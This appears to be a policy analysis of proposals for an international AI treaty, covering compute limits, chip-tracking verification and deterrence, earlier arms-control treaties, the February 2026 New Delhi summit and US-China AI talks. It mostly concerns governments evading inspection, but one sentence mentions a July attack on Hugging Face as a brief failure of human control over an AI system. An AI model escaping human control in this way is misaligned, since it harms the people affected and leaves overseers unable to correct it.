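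The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a better formula for when a treaty takes effect. It required ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by the United States, China and enough other countries to cover 90% of the world's AI chips.

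MIRI does not expect governments to sign all this at once, and proposes a sequence of steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for cyber attacks on critical infrastructure and begin counting the chips on their own territory. They would then open secure channels and notify each other of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits on training while jointly testing ways to verify them. The early steps would be worth taking even if the later ones never followed.

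### Treaties that let development continue

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder, "conditional" treaty that would allow frontier training under supervision. Developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause projects whose risks were unacceptable, and developers that passed could continue.

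This design depends on tests that do not yet work well enough. The British institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model unable to answer hard biology questions probably cannot help an amateur make a weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Regulators who paused every model with a high score would stop many harmless ones.

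Righetti therefore wants more convincing tests, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts can make a biological weapon with a model's help. Others would put the burden on developers to show that a model is safe. A treaty would have to specify which approach applies, because that determines what happens when the evidence is ambiguous.

The institutes would also have to accept one another's results, because some tests require access to a model's inner workings and governments may allow only their own institute to carry them out. For those tests, the American and Chinese institutes would each examine only their own country's models and rely on the other's report for the rest.

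Robert Trager and others propose that an international organization certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each government enforces agreed standards on its own developers, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. American aviation officials already use a similar approach when a foreign regulator falls below international safety standards, by barring that country's airlines from adding flights to the United States.

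Certification would address much of the American objection to global governance, because each legislature would write its own law and no foreign official would need to enter an American data centre. Its main weakness is that it covers only civilian AI, so a government could pass every check while secretly running a military project. The trade penalty would also put little pressure on the United States, which supplies much of what other countries want to buy.

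The proposals differ over which models to cover. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, sets the threshold at 10^21 operations, while the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10^25, 10,000 times higher. The gap suggests that nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

### How many chips inspectors would have to find

In practice, a limit on operations restricts what someone can do with a given number of chips. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, would complete about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days if it ran at 40% of capacity. A run of 10^26 operations in that time would need about 32,000 chips. At 700 watts each, they would draw more than 22 megawatts, not including cooling. A violator willing to take a year could complete the same run with about 7,900 chips.

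By the same calculation, a run of 10^24 operations, where the MIRI ban begins, needs only about 320 chips for 90 days, so a stricter limit is much harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

The task gets harder every year because developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. The table shows what happens to a run of 10^26 operations if that continues and the chips stay the same.

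| Years of progress | Operations needed for the same result | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 130 |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 |

After a little over four years, a training run just inside the MIRI limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today. After seven years, the cluster would be too small to appear in the register. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

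Governments could lower the limit every year, but inspections would then cover smaller and smaller computers, eventually including those of ordinary consumers. They could also try to slow the research that reduces the computing power needed for training. The MIRI draft provides for both. If its research restrictions halved the pace, so that efficiency took two years to triple, the 16-chip threshold would remain effective for nearly 14 years instead of seven.

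### Checking what the chips are doing

Verification requires inspectors to confirm that declared data centres do what their owners claim and that nobody is running an undeclared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describes six largely independent ways of doing this, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. These methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they suit a limit near 10^26 operations much better than MIRI's limit.

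The obvious way to start tracking chips is through sales records. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. A government could trace nearly all new chips to their buyers by monitoring a few factories. Older chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought the equivalent of 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each.

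Satellites can spot the power lines and waste heat of a large data centre, and inspectors can then visit to count the chips. They could also measure the traffic between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore fit network connections that are fast enough to serve users but too slow for large training runs to be practical. They would not need to read any of the data to do this.

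The operator of a training run would declare its code and data and save copies of the model along the way. To check the run, inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches of it on computers they trust and compare the results. If 5% of a long run's stretches were false, repeating 50 randomly chosen stretches would have about a 92% chance of exposing at least one false stretch.

Inspectors also need to know whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. Suppose inspectors estimate from a site's power meters that it performed 10^26 operations in three months, but its declared tasks add up to 7 × 10^25. The remaining 3 × 10^25 operations would be enough for a banned run at 30 times the MIRI limit.

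The methods differ in how ready they were when these proposals appeared in 2025 and in how much they would reveal about a company's work.

| Method | Readiness in 2025 | Trade secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | In use, with gaps from smuggling | Customers and quantities |
| Visits to data centres | Routine for nuclear sites, no treaty system for AI | Layout and equipment |
| Satellite images and power meters | In use, but matching power to particular work needs research | Size and level of activity |
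| Devices that read network traffic | Designs that still need building and testing | Possibly code, data and the model itself |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Research, with unsolved technical problems | Code, data and copies of the model |
| Security features inside chips | Some on sale, but not secure enough against a hostile state | Possibly a full record of the chip's work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available at once, reliability unknown | Whatever the person knows |

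The more a verification method reveals about compliance, the more confidential information it tends to expose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests running the sensitive checks on a small cluster guarded by both sides, using methods that keep the data confidential. Ideally, inspectors would learn only whether the run complied. Nobody had built such a system that rival governments could rely on, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features able to withstand attack by a capable state would take two to five years.

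A government that wanted to cheat could hide chips, spread the computing work across small sites or describe it falsely. Combining verification methods helps because evading one often leaves evidence that another can detect. For instance, a hidden data centre could escape inspection, but it would still use electricity and employ people who may reveal it.

Even honest inspectors could struggle to classify what they find. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that benign AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous AI work. The MIRI draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Months later, experts in London pointed out that developers already used AI to improve AI. If models can do AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how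 people use finished models, which is far more intrusive than monitoring training.

The United States has reasons to develop some of these tools even without a treaty. The AI Action Plan proposed checking the location of exported chips to prevent smuggling, and a treaty would need the same technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that if officials could verify how foreign buyers used their chips, they might not have to ban sales to whole countries, so American companies could sell more.

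### When cheating pays

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. Let p be the chance of detection, F the penalty and G the gain from cheating. A government that weighs only these three things has no reason to cheat if p × F is greater than G.

Suppose a secret training run is worth $50 billion to a government. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty must be more than $250 billion to deter it. Now suppose inspectors use four independent methods, each with a 30% chance of catching the run. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%, and the penalty needs to exceed only about $66 billion.

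The four methods may not be independent, though, because a government that controls the site, staff and records might defeat them all with the same deception. In the worst case, the chance of detection would stay at 30%, and the penalty would have to be about $167 billion.

Other governments must also be willing to punish the cheat. If there is only an even chance that they will, the required penalty doubles, from $66 billion to about $132 billion. Sanctions on the United States or China would hurt the countries that imposed them, so the real chance may be lower. Cheating must also be detected before the training run is complete, because otherwise the cheat keeps the model despite the penalty.

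No realistic penalty would deter a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military superiority, because it would expect to be able to ignore the sanctions. But a government that thought building superintelligence would probably kill its own citizens would have no reason to cheat. Verification therefore works best among governments that already see the danger as shared. Their situation is like an assurance game, in which each country prefers restraint if its rival does the same.

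### What earlier treaties relied on

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, has 191 parties and is the closest model for the MIRI draft. It has worked fairly well because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be counted. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with the help of about 1,400 cameras. Countries that accept inspection get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The MIRI draft offers a similar bargain, in which only members may own large clusters of AI chips.

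The nuclear treaty failed where countries stayed out, hid their work or left. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built bombs. Iraq joined but ran a secret programme until 1991, partly because inspectors mostly visited the sites it had declared. North Korea withdrew and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. To address these problems, the MIRI draft includes challenge inspections and requires countries to surrender chips before leaving, but nobody could safely force a nuclear power to do so.

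Chips, like uranium, are scarce and hard to produce. But a bomb needs about as much uranium now as it did in 1970, while the computing needed for a given AI model has been falling by about two-thirds a year, so inspectors would have to look for smaller amounts of computing every year.

Verifying an AI treaty could become like verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Inspectors would have little to count, since a weapons laboratory can be small and pass for a legal one. A training run on 32,000 chips is more like a nuclear plant, but one on 130 chips would be more like a laboratory. The American worry in 2001 about exposing commercial secrets would also apply to devices that read a data centre's traffic.

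The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has been the most successful of the three treaties. Every country has ratified it, and its parties have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. A few companies made most of these chemicals and could develop substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid for poorer ones to switch. The US Senate approved the protocol unanimously in 1988.

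The protocol also lets a two-thirds majority of its parties speed up the phase-out of chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all parties. The United States has accepted this for decades, which weakens the claim that it could never let an international body tighten a technical limit.

The ozone treaty was unusually easy to monitor. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, scientists detected the gas in the air and traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. A secret training run releases nothing that a distant instrument could identify so clearly. Frontier AI is also harder to replace than ozone-depleting chemicals were. Specialized models for medicine or driving could replace some of its uses, but a government that wants general superiority over its rivals would not accept them as substitutes.

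An AI treaty could still follow the two-step approach used for ozone, in which governments agreed on a general convention in 1985 and added specific limits two years later. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for a similar AI convention. It would let countries begin with reports and shared tests, and set numerical limits once verification improved.

### Enforcement, power and research

Critics can reasonably call the MIRI draft unenforceable against the countries that matter most, the United States and China, because nobody could compel either to comply without risking a war. Smaller states are easier to restrain because they depend on imported chips that last only a few years.

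Supporters can reply that arms control between superpowers has never depended on compulsion. Washington and Moscow destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under a 1987 treaty because each could inspect the other and resume production if the other cheated. The treaty collapsed in 2019, but it had brought three decades of benefits. This reply is more convincing for a treaty that aims to reduce risk than for the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues believe that even one superintelligence, built by anyone, could be fatal, so their treaty would have to prevent every attempt to build one, a standard no arms control treaty has met.

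The draft would also concentrate power. Amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees, so the United States and China could change every other member's duties without their consent. This would protect the United States from being outvoted, a main American worry about the UN. But it would be far worse than the UN for a country like Sierra Leone, whose foreign minister had already complained that a few states control AI. Governments could also misuse the power to track chips and researchers against their own citizens.

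Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous. They expect a private company to build superintelligence first, which could leave one to ten people in control of it. That comparison favours the treaty only if superintelligence is fairly close and somebody could control it. If it is many decades away, governments would gain new powers now to prevent a distant danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends limiting the checks to very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Both safeguards would make abuse harder, but checking only very large projects would also leave smaller clusters unmonitored.

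The objection about research is harder to answer. The draft restricts work on more efficient training, better AI chips and methods of spreading training across many sites. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. By the draft's estimate, leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so tracking them is feasible but very intrusive.

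A ban on publishing new ways to train AI might not survive in American courts. Since 1946, US law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is compatible with free speech. A ban on publishing AI research of this kind would affect many more people than the nuclear rule does, and would probably require the Court to decide.

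Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and try to keep them narrow. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate models could continue, and the treaty's technical body could approve larger training runs for safe purposes. But an improvement in training often helps both medical and general models, so some valuable research would be lost despite the exemptions.

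Biologists accepted a temporary freeze on some genetic experiments in the 1970s and relaxed the rules within a few years as they learned more about the risks. That freeze was short and covered a small part of one field, while the one MIRI proposes could last for decades. A milder treaty could leave research unrestricted, but governments would then have to cut its compute limit by about two-thirds every year to keep restricting the same models.

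## The New Delhi summit of February 2026

Three months after MIRI published its draft treaty, governments met in New Delhi for the fourth global AI summit and the first in a developing country. India called it the AI Impact Summit, and none of its seven working groups was devoted to limits on frontier training. On 20 February 2026 Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the meeting, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The next day India published the summit's declaration, which the United States had signed.

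A year earlier the United States had refused to sign the Paris statement, which was no more binding than the one from New Delhi.

### Kratsios's reasons

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios credited Vance's Paris speech with moving the debate from safety to opportunity. He argued that focusing on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, entrenches established companies and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. He gave no evidence for these effects.

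The claim about established companies has some support from Europe, where small technology suppliers lost business to Google and Facebook after the GDPR took effect. But Kratsios also said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, or about $175 billion each. A safety programme costing $10 million a year is tiny by comparison. The price of chips and electricity is probably a much bigger barrier to new competitors at the frontier than safety rules are.

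Kratsios feared that AI would meet the same fate as nuclear power, which he said had been abandoned for decades. The comparison has some force. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, so countries that rejected reactors and burned more coal made themselves less safe. But the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to turn voters against nuclear power, so anyone who fears the same for AI has a strong reason to prevent the first serious accident.

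Kratsios also told governments not to join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". On this view, an agreement achieves nothing unless it binds governments, and binding them takes away their freedom to decide.

Voluntary arrangements can be useful, though, and in the same speech Kratsios announced an initiative to develop industry-led standards for AI agents. A government also exercises its freedom to decide when it accepts a treaty. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the right to enter into international commitments is an attribute of sovereignty. This argument is weaker for small countries, which often have to accept or reject a treaty that larger ones wrote, but the United States would help write any serious AI treaty.

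Kratsios conceded that "regulatory and non-regulatory policy frameworks" that safeguard the public interest are necessary to earn people's trust. He said the two main limits on American adoption of AI were lack of trust and uncertainty about the rules. He wanted a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property and to prevent censorship, with separate rules for each sector and use.

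So he accepted that some regulation speeds up adoption, although his list left out biological weapons and loss of control. Trust also matters across borders. A hospital in Kenya that uses an American model has to rely on tests done in the United States, and it could trust them more if both countries had agreed on the tests.

### The Paris and New Delhi texts compared

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the declaration: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) gave an earlier count of 88, so a few endorsers probably joined late. Paraguay, the only country that had voted with the United States against the UN's scientific panel the week before, also signed.

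| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | One short paragraph, with praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits, a mention of companies' safety commitments and a promise of more work on "information integrity" | A paragraph on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", with support for voluntary industry measures and for policies that "enable innovation" |
| **Inclusion** | "Inclusive" AI, a smaller gap between rich and poor countries, and gender equality | Affordable access for all countries, skills and "social empowerment", with no mention of gender |
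| **Environment** | Sustainability as a priority, and support for an observatory of AI's energy use | Energy-efficient systems, and voluntary principles for building them |
| **Institutions** | The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Several voluntary platforms, with no mention of the UN |
| **Legal force** | None | None |
| **Signatories** | 61 countries by the usual count, including China, India and France but not the United States or Britain | 90 countries, including the United States, Britain, China, India, France and Russia |

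The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the New Delhi text. The Paris signatories had written little about safety, but they had at least presented their work as a continuation of the earlier summits. In New Delhi, governments only noted that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. They also recognized a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practices. Its use is voluntary, but it could help governments with few AI specialists.

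Most of the New Delhi declaration is about inclusion, although it does not contain the word "inclusive". The signatories took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to widen access to basic AI resources, and of a collection of successful projects for other countries to copy. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) overstates the charter's force by describing it as "committing nations" to expand access. The declaration calls the charter voluntary, and in UN usage governments that "take note" of something neither approve nor disapprove of it. Nolan lists ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's aims, but neither "ethical" nor "transparency" appears in the text.

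Governments acknowledged AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources but did not mention climate change. Their remedy was more efficient systems, which also lower costs, so a government that rejects climate policy could still support them.

The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about three pages. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) criticizes it for offering principles without accountability mechanisms, and expresses hope that the UN's Global Dialogue will supply them. The criticism is fair, but India would very likely have lost the American signature if it had included such mechanisms.

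### Why the United States signed

Brookings suggests that the American signature may show some openness to voluntary cooperation, although the administration rejects binding rules and new international bodies. That openness can explain only part of the change, because the Paris statement was voluntary too. The UN panel can't make binding rules either, and the United States had just voted against its members.

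The differences in content explain more. Press reports had linked the Paris refusal to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", and India's text contains neither. It also doesn't mention gender equality or the UN's role, and it includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty". An American official could sign it without endorsing any of the causes Kratsios attacked in his speech.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a draft dated 10 February, six days before the summit opened, that differs from the final text only in spelling and grammar. India therefore did not cut anything of substance at the last minute to win over Washington. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reports that India delayed publication by a day to gather more signatures, not to rewrite the text. But the draft's cover sheet is marked "revised",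 so American diplomats may have influenced an earlier version.

ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, argues that India's engineers, data and market make it indispensable to the United States. On the day Kratsios spoke, India joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains. In a joint statement, printed in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), the two governments said they hoped to move beyond "the paralysis of fear". They described the failure to lead in AI, rather than the advance of AI itself, as a significant risk to the free world.

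Refusing to sign India's declaration the next day would have embarrassed a new partner, and signing it had no drawback. This explanation is an inference, because Kratsios did not mention the declaration in his speech, but it fits the administration's other choices. American officials were willing to sign a vague multilateral text if it gave no role to the UN and supported the spread of AI.

### India's priorities as host

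India had sounded further from Washington at the Paris summit, where, The Wire reported, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "governance and standards" to manage AI's risks. In New Delhi he said AI should serve a global common good, according to The Statesman's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). His technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised "a Global South-led perspective on AI governance" that balances innovation with equity, as quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026).

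The organizers chose people, planet and progress as the summit's three themes. They gave each of the seven working groups a subject, such as skills, science or access to AI resources. More than 100 countries took part in the groups, according to India's Press Information Bureau. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the result as a shift from the existential risks discussed at Bletchley to AI's real-world effects.

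India had several reasons to put access ahead of restriction, the most obvious being that it uses far more frontier AI than it builds. According to The Asia Group, the government planned to buy 20,000 advanced chips, which would double the country's AI computing capacity. That implies a total of about 40,000 chips. If they were as fast as Nvidia's H100, one training run of 10^26 operations would occupy nearly all of them for a little over two months. India has chosen to focus on public services and on models for its 22 official languages, which need much less computing power.

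A limit on training frontier AI models would have little effect on India today, but it could stop the country from catching up later. India has long refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on the grounds that it unfairly lets five countries keep their weapons while forbidding them to everyone else. A cap on AI training that took effect while American and Chinese companies were far ahead would invite the same complaint.

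India also wanted investment. Nolan reported that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology within two years. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $210 billion between them, but over seven to nine years, so much of that money would arrive after the period Vaishnaw described. American companies announced deals all week. Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) noted that a forum for AI safety had become a place for governments to do business with AI companies, most of them American.

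A host also wants many signatories, and the voluntary wording that critics disliked made it possible for the United States, China, Iran and Israel to endorse the same declaration. China was almost absent from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*).

Some Indians thought their government had left out the hardest subject, lost jobs. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was still waiting for that discussion. Millions of people in India work in software and business services, and the executives who spoke in New Delhi were promoting tools that do some of the same work.

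### What the companies promised

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers took part. According to The Asia Group, the companies voluntarily promised to publish anonymized usage statistics by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, and to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultures.

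Usage statistics would help governments see which jobs AI is changing, and the companies currently hold most of that information. Testing in more languages could also improve safety, because a safeguard developed mainly in English may fail in Tamil or Swahili.

But the promises are much narrower than the ones companies made at Seoul in 2024, when they agreed not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own threshold. Nobody in New Delhi withdrew the Seoul commitments, but the new ones did not mention them. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors", but that none of these topics appeared in the official outcome. Stuart Russell was more hopeful, calling any commitments "a good sign" that might start a process leading to binding agreements.

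Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and warned that AI could make a global totalitarian regime possible. He wanted to prevent this by spreading the development of AI more widely. His argument supports giving countries like India more access, but wider development would also increase the number of developers that any safety agreement has to cover.

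### What holds poorer countries back

Kratsios's argument about development matters more than his other arguments in a debate at the UN, where poorer countries have most of the votes. If safety rules keep useful technology from poor people, the rules harm those least able to bear the loss.

Kratsios said that developing countries lack the finance and technical skill to adopt AI, barriers that rich countries do not face. He thought regulation slowed adoption in rich countries as well, so on his own account it can't explain why poorer ones are falling further behind.

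Others described similar obstacles. Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance, which plans to sell computing capacity on a large scale, called the cost of computing the central bottleneck. The declaration's signatories named digital infrastructure and affordable connections as prerequisites for using AI. Both require electricity, which about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa lack at home, and a data centre needs a supply that rarely fails. Brookings also found that countries that want to use AI fear "economic and regulatory barriers", so regulation is part of the problem, but hardly the largest part.

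Kratsios had one good example of a security rule that harmed developing countries. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a "diffusion framework" that limited exports of advanced chips and put India in a less favoured group. Trump's officials abandoned it in 2025. But the United States wrote the rule alone, without asking India, and an international agreement would at least have given Indian negotiators a chance to object.

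Rules on frontier training apply to developers and would affect poorer countries mainly through higher prices or later releases. The effect on prices should be small. Kratsios said that about a billion people use the leading American AI platforms. A developer with that many users could pay for a $10 million-a-year safety programme with one cent a year from each user.

Delays could do more harm. If an existing medical model saves 15,000 lives a year in poorer countries and a better one would save 20,000, a rule that holds back the new model for three months would mean 1,250 more deaths. The rule is still worth having if it prevents a larger loss, and poor countries have fewer hospitals and smaller reserves to help them survive an epidemic or a cyber attack. Both long delays and weak safeguards could hurt them, which is a reason to keep reviews short and to apply them only to the most capable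 models.

Researchers from developing countries treated safety and development as compatible. At the summit, fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which will carry out safety research and training suited to their countries.

If finance is the main barrier, money would help more than deregulation. In New Delhi, Guterres called for a global AI fund with a $3 billion target, according to The Asia Group. NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) reported that Macron also attended. France signed the declaration, although the text left out much of what the Paris signatories had endorsed.

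Guterres's fund would be less than 0.5 percent of what the four American companies planned to spend that year. At about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, the fund's $3 billion would buy 96,000 chips, or 960 for each of 100 countries, with nothing left for electricity or staff. With 960 chips, a country could run and adapt existing models for its schools and clinics, but a single training run of 10^26 operations would take more than eight years. The fund could therefore help countries use AI, but it would not make them independent of the companies that build it.

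### Buying the American stack

The United States proposed its own ways to address both barriers. Four American agencies and a new World Bank fund would help countries pay for AI systems. A Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send volunteers to help foreign governments use them. The White House also announced a National Champions Initiative, under which the Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in its export packages.

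These offers respond to real needs, and the Paris statement came with no comparable help. But much of the finance is for buying American products. Economists call this tied aid, and it usually costs the recipient more because other suppliers can't compete for the contract.

Kratsios presented the purchases as a way to achieve "real AI sovereignty", meaning owning and using the best technology under local control. He thought complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country. Brookings agrees that most countries cannot build every layer of the technology themselves, and recommends that they identify what they depend on others for, buy from several suppliers and insist on compatible systems.

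Kratsios said of the infrastructure American companies would build abroad, "They build it; it's yours." How true that is depends on what a country buys. If relations with Washington deteriorate, chips in a government's own data centre and models with published weights will keep working, although the chips will need software updates and, within a few years, replacement. But the country can suddenly lose access to a model that runs on a foreign company's servers.

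Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said at the summit that every government and hospital needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Mensch sells an alternative to American models, but many others shared his concern. Nolan reported that Trump's recent attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark, an American ally, had made Europeans more doubtful about American partnerships. Yoshua Bengio told her that countries without a trustworthy partner should prepare a "Plan B".

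Keeping data at home does not fully protect it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Kratsios offered strong encryption as a safeguard. This works if only the customer holds the keys, but a cloud service usually has to decrypt data to process it, unless it uses special hardware.

Dependence could also limit a country's freedom to make its own rules. Kratsios promised "sovereign policies within your borders", but six months earlier Trump had threatened to restrict chip exports to countries with digital taxes or digital market rules. A government whose hospitals relied on American chips would have to consider that threat before regulating an American company.

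A second supplier greatly reduces the danger. If a single supplier has a 5% chance each year of cutting a country off, the chance of at least one cutoff in ten years is about 40%. With two independent suppliers, each able to keep essential services running, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%, or about 2.5% over ten years. For this, the country needs spare capacity and systems that can switch between suppliers. Two American companies would not count as independent, because one order from Washington could stop both.

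India is in a good position to bargain for such arrangements. The Asia Group thinks India joined Pax Silica as a hedge, since it has made separate mineral deals with Argentina, Chile and Zambia. American companies want its 1.4 billion customers, so it can demand local data centres and work for Indian firms. The Gambia and Fiji, which signed the same declaration, can't ask for as much.

Most countries that buy the American stack will gain capability and lose some independence. That can be a reasonable exchange for a country that has no AI industry to protect and badly needs better services. But "sovereignty", Kratsios's word, is a poor description of the exchange unless the contract lets the buyer keep the system running without the seller.

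### Local rules and American states

Kratsios said that AI governance must serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people, and so it must be local", although the Trump administration was trying to stop American states from regulating AI.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws through a budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed officials to identify laws they considered too burdensome and to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had passed them. In the same order, he called for a federal law to override many state rules, with exceptions that included child safety. Congress had not passed one when Kratsios spoke.

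State laws should be better than national ones by Kratsios's test. California has almost 40 million people, more than most of the countries that signed the declaration, and an elected legislature that is closer to them than Congress is. In 2025, California passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The administration has a reasonable case for a single national law. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a strict rule in California also affects Texans, who never voted for it. Fifty different laws could also be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. But the same reasoning applies between countries. A developer that sells worldwide would find one common rule easier to follow than 193 national ones, and Europeans have no vote on a rule made in Washington.

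Kratsios could answer with the accountability argument he later made at the UN. But that is an argument for national democracy, so "local" is the wrong word. It also counts against the December order, because the president set out to weaken state laws without a new statute after the Senate had refused almost unanimously to block them.

A better version of the principle is subsidiarity, an idea from European law that assigns each decision to the lowest level of government that can handle the problem. A city or state can decide how its schools use AI, and a national government can set the rules for medical software. But an engineered epidemic would cross state and national borders. Under subsidiarity, the administration's case for overriding the states is therefore strongest for frontier models, where the dangers are least local, and so is the case for an international agreement.

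## Talks with China and the G20 in 2026

Seven months after Kratsios told governments in New Delhi that the United States rejected global governance of AI, Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The same month, American officials asked the G20 not to create any new body to oversee AI.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who later presented the Declaration on AI Opportunity, had outlined this position on 1 June 2026. According to Nextgov, he said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but was discussing with other countries how to coordinate on "real-world harms" such as cyber attacks, risks to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes. He said the administration had not yet decided what to do.

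Three days earlier, the G7 (2026), a smaller group of rich democracies that includes the United States, had agreed on a ministerial declaration with commitments on AI safety.

Helberg did not list loss of control, but his category overlaps with it. The July attack on Hugging Face was both a cyber attack and a brief failure of human control. A government that cooperates only on visible harms will still have to ask why an AI system caused them.

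### What the two governments announced

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. By then, US and Chinese officials had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Both men are mainly responsible for economic policy.

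In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two countries would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round of dialogue in November, and establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House announced the same two arrangements but called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November.

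The main difference was over that name. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's statement kept "artificial intelligence", and Reuters reported that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term. In October American officials also pressed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to use "superintelligence" in an official statement, which puzzled some members of the committee responsible for the statement, according to The Insider's *Трамп исключил глав МВФ и Всемирного банка из числа участников саммита G20* (2026).

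Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI as a whole, which could cause practical problems. If negotiators ever draft a limit on superintelligence, they will first have to agree whether it covers ordinary AI tools such as translation apps.

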